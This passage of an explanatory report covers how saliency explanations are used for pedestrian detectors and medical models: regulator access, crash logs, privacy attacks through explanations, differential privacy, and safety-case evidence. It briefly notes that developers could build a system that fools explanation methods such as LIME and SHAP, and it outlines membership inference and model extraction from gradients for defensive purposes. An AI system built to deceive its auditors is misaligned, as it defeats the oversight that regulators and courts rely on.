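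A regulator could reduce the 24 maps to one by prescribing the explanation method, the replacement value and the target box before any crash. That map might still be unfaithful, and dishonest developers who know the method could design a system to fool it, as the attack on LIME and SHAP showed. The regulator should therefore choose a method that has revealed planted shortcuts in similar detectors, and keep some of the test frames secret.

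A better reply is to give the man's expert independent access to the model. She could run the stripe test herself, using the recorded frames and the exact version of the detector, and investigate her own questions rather than only dispute the maker's results. EU law contains some powers of this kind. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office may order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, but mainly for systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. Neither power applies directly to the detector in a car, so the expert's access would depend on the court or on vehicle law.

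The third reply is to keep logs. If the car signs and timestamps its records as it creates them, the maker can't select a more convenient version after the crash. The maker could still leave out inconvenient data from the start, so someone else should specify what the car has to record. Logs don't show why the detector produced its output, but the expert needs them to rerun it. Independent access and logs together answer most of the objection, and a fixed method is the fallback when the expert can't get access.

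### How explanations reveal training data

Giving outsiders more information about a model can also expose the people whose data trained it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's scan, and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If all the training scans came from cancer patients, confirming that the scan was among them reveals the patient's diagnosis.

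Explanations help because a model often behaves differently on examples it has learned from. Suppose a model computes an internal total $z$ for a scan and converts it into a score $p$ for "lesion":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

A training scan that the model has nearly memorised might score 0.99, which gives a slope of 0.0099. A similar new scan might score 0.80, which gives a slope of 0.16. If $z$ responds to the pixels in much the same way for both scans, the values in the new scan's gradient map are about 16 times as large, and their variance is about 260 times as large. An attacker could therefore guess that scans with low-variance maps were in the training data.

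In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that the variance of gradient-based explanations can separate training examples from others, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, also leaked whether an example was in the training data, but generally less than raw gradients did in the study's experiments.

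In the scan example, the scores of 0.99 and 0.80 already show the difference, so the map adds little risk if the service also displays scores. It adds the most risk when the service otherwise shows only the label. Scaling every map to the same maximum would hide the size of the gradients, but their pattern could still differ in revealing ways.

*SoK* describes two other ways explanations can leak information about training data. An explanation can reveal how close an example lies to the decision boundary, or show an attacker which changes to try to test whether the model is more robust on training examples. Explaining the whole model instead of single outputs doesn't avoid the problem. The survey cites work in which an interpretable surrogate was more vulnerable to membership inference than the black box it imitated.

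As with the shortcut audits, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose a hospital trained its model on 1,000 of 100,000 patients. If an attack flags 70% of the patients in the training data and 30% of the others, only 700 of the 30,400 patients it flags, or 2.3%, were in the training data. If it instead flags 5% of the patients in the training data and 0.1% of the others, 50 of the 149 patients it flags, or 34%, were in the training data. A team testing its own model should therefore measure how many training records an attack can identify at a very low false-alarm rate.

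Attackers may also try to recover what an image model's training data looked like. One method, model inversion, extracts the typical features of a class. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites research by Zhao and colleagues that improved model inversion by using saliency maps from image classifiers. *DeepLeak* (2026), which proposes a way to harden explanations against membership leakage, lists attacks that reconstruct faces from explanations and others that infer a person's race or gender. It also describes attacks that reconstructed a model's private inputs from Shapley values and worked on leading commercial platforms.

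The danger depends on what each class represents. In a face-recognition system, each class may be one person, so a typical example is that person's face. The class "pedestrian" covers thousands of people, so inverting it would more likely produce a generic figure. Membership inference is also less alarming for street images, since the attacker must already have the frame. None of these results gives a leakage rate for pedestrian detectors. A team could estimate one by holding out some frames from the drives it trains on, then testing whether a program can distinguish them from the training frames more accurately when it has the maps as well as the boxes and scores.

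### How explanations reveal the model

An attacker may want a copy of the model, either to avoid paying for it or to search for inputs that fool it. Gradients are especially useful for this. In a linear model with $d$ inputs,

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

the attacker has to find $d + 1$ numbers. For a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, so it takes 150,529 predictions to work out all of them. A single gradient contains every $w_i$ at once, and one prediction then gives $b$.

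Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to a common type of two-layer network, in which each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. The gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on, so when an attacker changes the input gradually and one unit switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's contribution. Milli and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn the whole network with a number of gradient queries that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In their tests, practical shortcuts needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that use predictions. The proof doesn't cover a full-size detector, but it is a good reason not to give raw gradients to untrusted users.

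A D-RISE map reveals less, because the method uses only the detector's outputs. Someone who can already run the detector freely learns nothing new from the map, but it gives anyone else a summary of thousands of runs. Counterfactuals leak information in a different way. They usually lie close to the decision boundary, so an attacker can use them to locate it.

### What protection costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what a program releases. For two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records, and any set $S$ of possible releases, the program $M$ must satisfy

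$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more protection, which programs achieve by adding random noise. Suppose a map scores 100 regions, and one person's records can change each score by at most 0.001, or 0.1 in total. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 to every score. If the stripes truly score 0.05 more than the woman's head, the noise will reverse their order about 38% of the time. With only five large regions, the standard deviation drops to 0.007 and the order is almost always right, but the map shows little detail. Each additional map also weakens the protection. Under the simplest accounting rule, a hundred maps with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each add up to $\varepsilon = 10$, which guarantees very little protection.

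For a deep network, it is hard to prove how much one person's records can change a map. Developers can instead add the noise during training and limit the influence of each example. Every explanation they later compute from that model has the same protection, as long as they don't use the training data again. This training usually makes the detector less accurate, possibly especially for groups with few training examples. The team should therefore count missed children again, since more private maps would not justify more misses. *DeepLeak* cites earlier work that adapted this kind of training to produce accurate explanations with little loss of privacy. "Accurate" can mean close to the map without noise, so a team should still run its own faithfulness tests.

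Differential privacy for the training data doesn't hide the model's parameters or the image that someone submits for explanation. Companies restrict access to protect these and their trade secrets, but the restrictions also make a detector's faults harder to find. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the expert in the court case could test the stripes in 333 frames, at three runs per frame, but she couldn't compute a single D-RISE map with 5,000 masks. A coarse map might not separate a pedestrian's feet from the stripes beneath them.

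It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each recipient:

| Recipient | What they should get | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training frames, gradients and full maps | Misuse of many people's images | Personal accounts and access records |
| Independent investigator | The exact detector, the recorded frames and unlimited queries | A copy of the model | Tests in a secure facility, from which only results leave |
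| Hospital or fleet operator | Error rates, known limits, and maps if user tests showed a benefit | Membership inference through repeated queries | Coarser maps and a query limit |
| Affected person | The system's role, the main reasons and the records about them | Exposure of other people in the frames | Blurring of bystanders, no gradients |
| Public | Error rates by group and how testers measured them | Identification of people in very small groups | A minimum group size |

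### The people in front of the camera

None of these defences stops the camera from filming the woman on the crossing. The frame shows her face whether or not anyone explains the detection, and an engineer who publishes a saliency map laid over the frame also publishes her picture. EU data-protection law still applies to such personal data under the amended AI Act.

A pedestrian's privacy conflicts with the need for logs. A car that keeps only the 30 seconds before and after each crash stores 1,800 frames per crash at 30 frames per second, instead of 108,000 for every hour of driving. But it would lose the frames in which the detector missed someone and no crash followed. Keeping the boxes and scores for the whole drive would help a little, since they contain no pictures, though they can't show whom the detector missed. Blurring faces before storage may change the result of rerunning the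 detector on the stored frames, because it relies heavily on the head and upper body. The maker could blur the copies it shares and keep the original frames under seal for investigators.

Fairness tests need even more sensitive data, since labels for skin tone may reveal a person's ethnic origin. The Omnibus allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must not share the sensitive data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission doesn't apply directly to cars, so a car maker would need a legal basis in data-protection law. Because providers can't share the data, an outside auditor of a lesion detector would probably have to send its test program to the provider and receive only the miss rates.

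## Deciding what the explanation may support in a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and assumptions. The international definition quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) requires the assumptions to be explicit. An explanation can serve as evidence, but its value depends on how many assumptions are needed to connect it to the claim.

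| | Supportable | Unsupportable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Auditors using these maps recognise most detectors that rely heavily on stripes | The detector is safe |
| Evidence | They recognised 18 of 20 detectors with a planted stripe shortcut and wrongly flagged 6 of 20 without one | The maps for 500 detected pedestrians look right |
| Assumptions | Planted shortcuts resemble natural ones, and the real audit uses the same settings and similar auditors | The maps are faithful, a detector that uses the person finds nearly everyone, and the car brakes in time |

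The team would have to support each assumption in the right-hand column separately. Once it had measured how many people the detector finds and whether the car brakes for them, the maps would add almost no support for the claim.

Even good evidence usually covers only part of what a detector does. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents safety arguments only for classification and marks localisation, detection timing and object tracking as undeveloped. Similarly, a claim about stripes does not show whether the detector's bounding boxes are in the right place and appear soon enough.

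### What explanations cannot do for safety

Explanations of tested inputs don't cover untested ones. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight, and 5% of the pedestrians the car meets appear at night, when nobody has tested it. The overall miss rate could then be as high as

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 6\%$$

Faithful maps of daylight frames don't lower this limit, because the detector may use different features at night. Only night tests can lower it.

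A correct explanation of a faulty detector doesn't repair it. A detector that misses 30% of pedestrians away from crossings still misses 30% of them after a developer learns that it relies on crossing stripes. The developer has to retrain it and count the misses again. In the CW-Net cyclist test, the display gave a useful warning about the planner, but a separate safety system applied the brakes.

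An explanation can also come too late. Atakishiyev and colleagues group explanations by the time available, from milliseconds for a sudden obstacle to years after a trip. They cite an experiment in which drivers with 4 seconds' warning reacted faster than drivers with 7 seconds, but took over control less well. D-RISE needs more than a minute per map, so it is too slow to help with a sudden obstacle or a takeover. It may help developers prevent later accidents, and the safety case should cite it only for that.

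### The case for including explanations

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations belong in a safety case, and its example safety argument uses them as evidence for sub-claims. But Jia and colleagues accept that explaining one instance doesn't show that a model is robust, and that explanations alone are not enough to assure safety. Their position is compatible with the limits above. For the pedestrian detector, an audit could support the sub-claim that the team searched for stripe shortcuts with a method that usually finds them.

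*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) goes further and makes explainability a "core safety function". It proposes building explanations into the safety processes of Britain's National Health Service, whose standards require a safety case and a hazard log. The log records possible harms and the measures against them. Recording a suspected shortcut there is sensible, because someone then has to follow it up. Listing explanations as the protection against wrong predictions would require evidence that they protect users, and the Michigan trial with doctors found no clear protective benefit.

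Atakishiyev and colleagues list five safety uses of explanations in driving: helping people take control, finding faults afterwards, exposing security weaknesses, improving the system over time, and showing compliance with regulations. In one of their examples, researchers put a sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could prompt a passenger to intervene. It could, but seeing the number alone might be enough to prompt them, and the car's display already showed it.

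Atakishiyev and colleagues' own experiment gives weaker support. They asked Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, to explain six driving scenes. It answered ordinary questions about three scenes correctly. When asked misleading questions about two others, it described a red traffic light that wasn't there and explained a left turn when the car was turning right. In the sixth scene, the car drove through a red light, and the model answered that the light was turning green. The researchers rightly consider a wrong explanation of an unsafe action the worst combination, since it may reassure a passenger who should intervene.

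Even Video-LLaVA's correct answers don't show why the car acted as it did, because the model received only the video and the question, not the computation that controlled the car. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose using logs of actions and explanations to investigate crashes that had no witnesses. If a separate model like Video-LLaVA generated the explanations, an investigator would learn more from the car's own records.

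### Other evidence for the same claim

A team can write a safety case without explanations. The developers of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system, did so for a detector that doesn't explain its outputs. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, they followed the AMLAS guidance, which results in 34 pieces of evidence, including tests on data kept out of training. SMIRK also checks for inputs unlike its training data. But the developers themselves judged the evidence sufficient. SMIRK also runs in a simulator under very narrow conditions, and a car on public roads would need much more evidence.

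Suppose a safety case claims that a car rarely hits pedestrians who are away from crossings because its detector misses few of them. Several kinds of evidence are more directly relevant to this claim than a saliency map.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Whether the car brakes in staged situations | Situations nobody staged | Ideas for new scenarios |
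| Error rates by condition | How often the detector misses people at night or in rain | The cause of the misses | A possible cause to test |
| Uncertainty monitor | What share of misses trigger an alarm | Misses without an alarm | Features the monitor may overlook |
| Independent backup, such as radar braking | Whether the car stops when the detector fails | Failures that affect both systems | A possible shared cause |

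For error rates, the number of independent trials matters, even if the detector makes no mistakes. If it misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, no misses in 300 trials still allow a miss rate of about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians away from crossings every day would miss about 100 of them. If the team spreads the 300 trials evenly over ten conditions, it can only rule out a miss rate above about 10% in each. And 300 consecutive frames of the same man are closer to one trial than to 300.

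Backup systems can reduce the risk much further, as long as they fail in different situations. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 2%, both miss 0.02% of pedestrians if their failures are independent. But if the radar misses 30% of the people the detector misses, perhaps because both have trouble with small children, both miss 0.3%, or 15 times as many. Directly showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 trials without a joint miss. If maps or a surrogate model suggest that size causes the detector's misses, the team should count joint misses among children first.

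Engineers can also argue for a safety measure without explaining the network. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) add a cautious processing step after the detector's usual filtering to counter badly placed pedestrian boxes. When they translated their argument for this step into formal logic, they found that it lacked some necessary claims. Writing out every step between "the maps look right" and "the detector is safe" would likewise expose gaps.

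### Working backwards from a crash

A manufacturer can use error rates to estimate how likely another failure is, but not to explain a particular crash. Khen Elimelech of King's College London makes this point in *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, an article in The Brighter Side of News about his team's research. The team uses actual causality, a theory for identifying what caused a specific past event.

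Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, look for the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces a simulated crash:

1. List the obstacles the car observed before the crash.
2. Remove some of the obstacles and run the same driving software again.
3. Check whether the car still hits the same obstacle. Hitting a different one counts as a different failure.
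4. Repeat this for every combination, and keep the smallest set that still causes the original crash.

Ten observed obstacles can form 1,024 combinations, so the team also developed a faster search. It removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's responsibility for the crash, then tries those with the highest estimates first. The table gives median results for eight crashes on tracks with 15 obstacles.

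| Search | Simulation runs | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,152 | 3 |
| Fast search | 109 | 9.5 |
| Fast search, then removing unneeded obstacles | 399 | 3 |

According to The Brighter Side of News, the team says the method takes "orders of magnitude less computational effort". In these results, it reduced computation at most about elevenfold, and only about threefold for explanations of the same size. With six obstacles, trying every combination took 64 runs and less computation than either fast search.

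The method treats each obstacle as either present or absent. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, also let obstacles move, and define an obstacle's responsibility as

$$r = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the original crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the old measure gave all five a score of 1. With the new measure, obstacle 8 scored 0.90 and obstacle 0 scored 0.36, because the smallest changes found were 0.11 and 1.78. Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 crashes in two simulators. They compared how early the two rankings included all the obstacles in each possible explanation, and the new ranking did better in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other.

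In the same example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were enough to cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. Removing obstacle 0 from the full track would have prevented the crash, although it was not one of those three. A crash report should therefore state both what was enough to cause the crash and what would have prevented it.

The method might miss the fault entirely in the case of the man who stepped out between parked cars. He was away from any crossing, and removing or moving obstacles can't show that the detector would have found him if there had been stripes under his feet. Elimelech and colleagues also keep the track fixed, so an investigator who treated road markings as part of the track could never identify them as a cause. To do that, she would have to treat the markings as something she can add or remove.

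She would also need an accurate reconstruction of the street and the exact driving software, because the method explains the simulated crash. Both studies assume that only the surroundings vary between runs, but sensor noise might change the outcome of a real crash. A successful analysis could still give the safety case a new scenario test and show whether a repair prevents that crash, but it can't show how often similar crashes will happen.

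### Accept, restrict or reject

Before the shortcut audit of the pedestrian detector, the team writes down what each result will allow it to claim in the safety case. The thresholds below are only examples. The map audit tests the auditors on detectors with and without planted shortcuts. The stripe test uses 300 frames from different drives, each showing a pedestrian on a crossing whom the real detector found. The team paints out the stripes and counts how many of these pedestrians the detector then misses.

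| Decision | Map audit | Stripe test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | At 95% confidence, auditors miss at most 10% of shortcuts and wrongly flag at most 10% of clean detectors. A clear result counts as evidence against a stripe shortcut. | The detector loses nobody. The safety case may claim that at most about 1% of such detections depend on stripes. |
| Restrict | Auditors do better than with a blob at the centre of each box, but fail either limit. The maps may only suggest what to test. | It loses 1 to 15 people. The car may drive only where a tested backup covers such misses. |
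| Reject | Auditors do no better than with the blob. The team removes the maps from the safety case. | It loses more than 15 people. The team retrains the detector. |

The auditors recognise 18 of the 20 detectors with the shortcut and wrongly flag 6 of the 20 without it. A separate group that sees only blobs recognises 9 and wrongly flags 8. The real maps clearly help, but at 95% confidence the auditors could be missing up to 28% of shortcuts and wrongly flagging up to 51% of clean detectors. The team therefore decides to use the maps only to suggest tests. To meet the 10% limit for missed shortcuts, the team would need 61 detectors with the shortcut, of which the auditors missed only two.

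In the stripe test, the detector loses 4 of the 300 pedestrians, and none when the team paints out an equal area of plain road instead. At 95% confidence, the true share could be as high as 3%. The team again decides to restrict. It may let the car drive on routes where radar braking has passed its own tests with pedestrians away from crossings, or retrain the detector and test it again.

Testing several versions of a detector makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A detector that loses exactly 1% of people has about a 5% chance of losing none in 300 frames. If the team tested five such versions, each on new frames, the chance that at least one would pass is about 23%. The safety case should therefore list every version tested, and the team should set a stricter threshold if it expects many attempts.

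Even if the detector passes the stripe test, the safety case still needs the detector's miss rates away from crossings, because a detector that doesn't use stripes can miss people for other reasons.

### What to report and when to test again

A reader of the safety case needs enough information to repeat the audit and recognise when it no longer applies:

- **Model version:** the detector's weights, image processing, confidence threshold and box filtering.
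- **Method settings:** for D-RISE, the number and size of the masks, the replacement value, the target box, the random seed and the software version.
- **Baselines:** results for the blob, random rankings and painted patches of plain road.
- **Failures:** missed shortcuts, false alarms, inconclusive frames and earlier versions that failed.
- **User group:** who read the maps, how much training and time they had, and whether anyone had warned them about stripes.
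- **Scope:** the places, weather and light in the test frames, and how many separate drives they came from.

Sarpong and Commey identify five method settings that determine what an attribution means: how the method represents a missing feature, what it compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, how it alters the input, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Not all five apply to every method. D-RISE, for example, follows no path and passes nothing back through the network.

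A standard form can help, such as the model card for driving systems, with a checklist for developers, that Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues (2025) describe in *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development*. They note that developers fill in the cards themselves and that companies may withhold details to protect intellectual property. An assessor should therefore be able to see the records behind the card.

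The report also shows why the list should include baselines and failures. The project extended D-RISE to a detector with several cameras, and the report lists the background's influence on the maps as a weakness of the method. That influence may come from the method, or the detector itself may be relying on the background. Only a control test, such as painting over the background, can show which.

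Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations when they update a model. Other changes can also invalidate the evidence:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New detector weights, even after brief retraining | Miss rates, stripe test and maps |
| New model design | The same tests, and the map audit with planted shortcuts |
| New camera, image processing or confidence threshold | Miss rates, stripe test and maps |
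| New city, season or time of day | Miss rates and stripe test on frames from the new conditions |
| New explanation software or settings | Map audit |
| New group of auditors or a different display | Map audit with the new auditors or display |
| A crash the safety case didn't anticipate | Crash analysis, then every test whose assumptions it contradicts |

The team must run the stripe test on an updated detector even if its overall miss rate is unchanged. The new version may find more people on crossings and fewer elsewhere, and the old maps would not show this.
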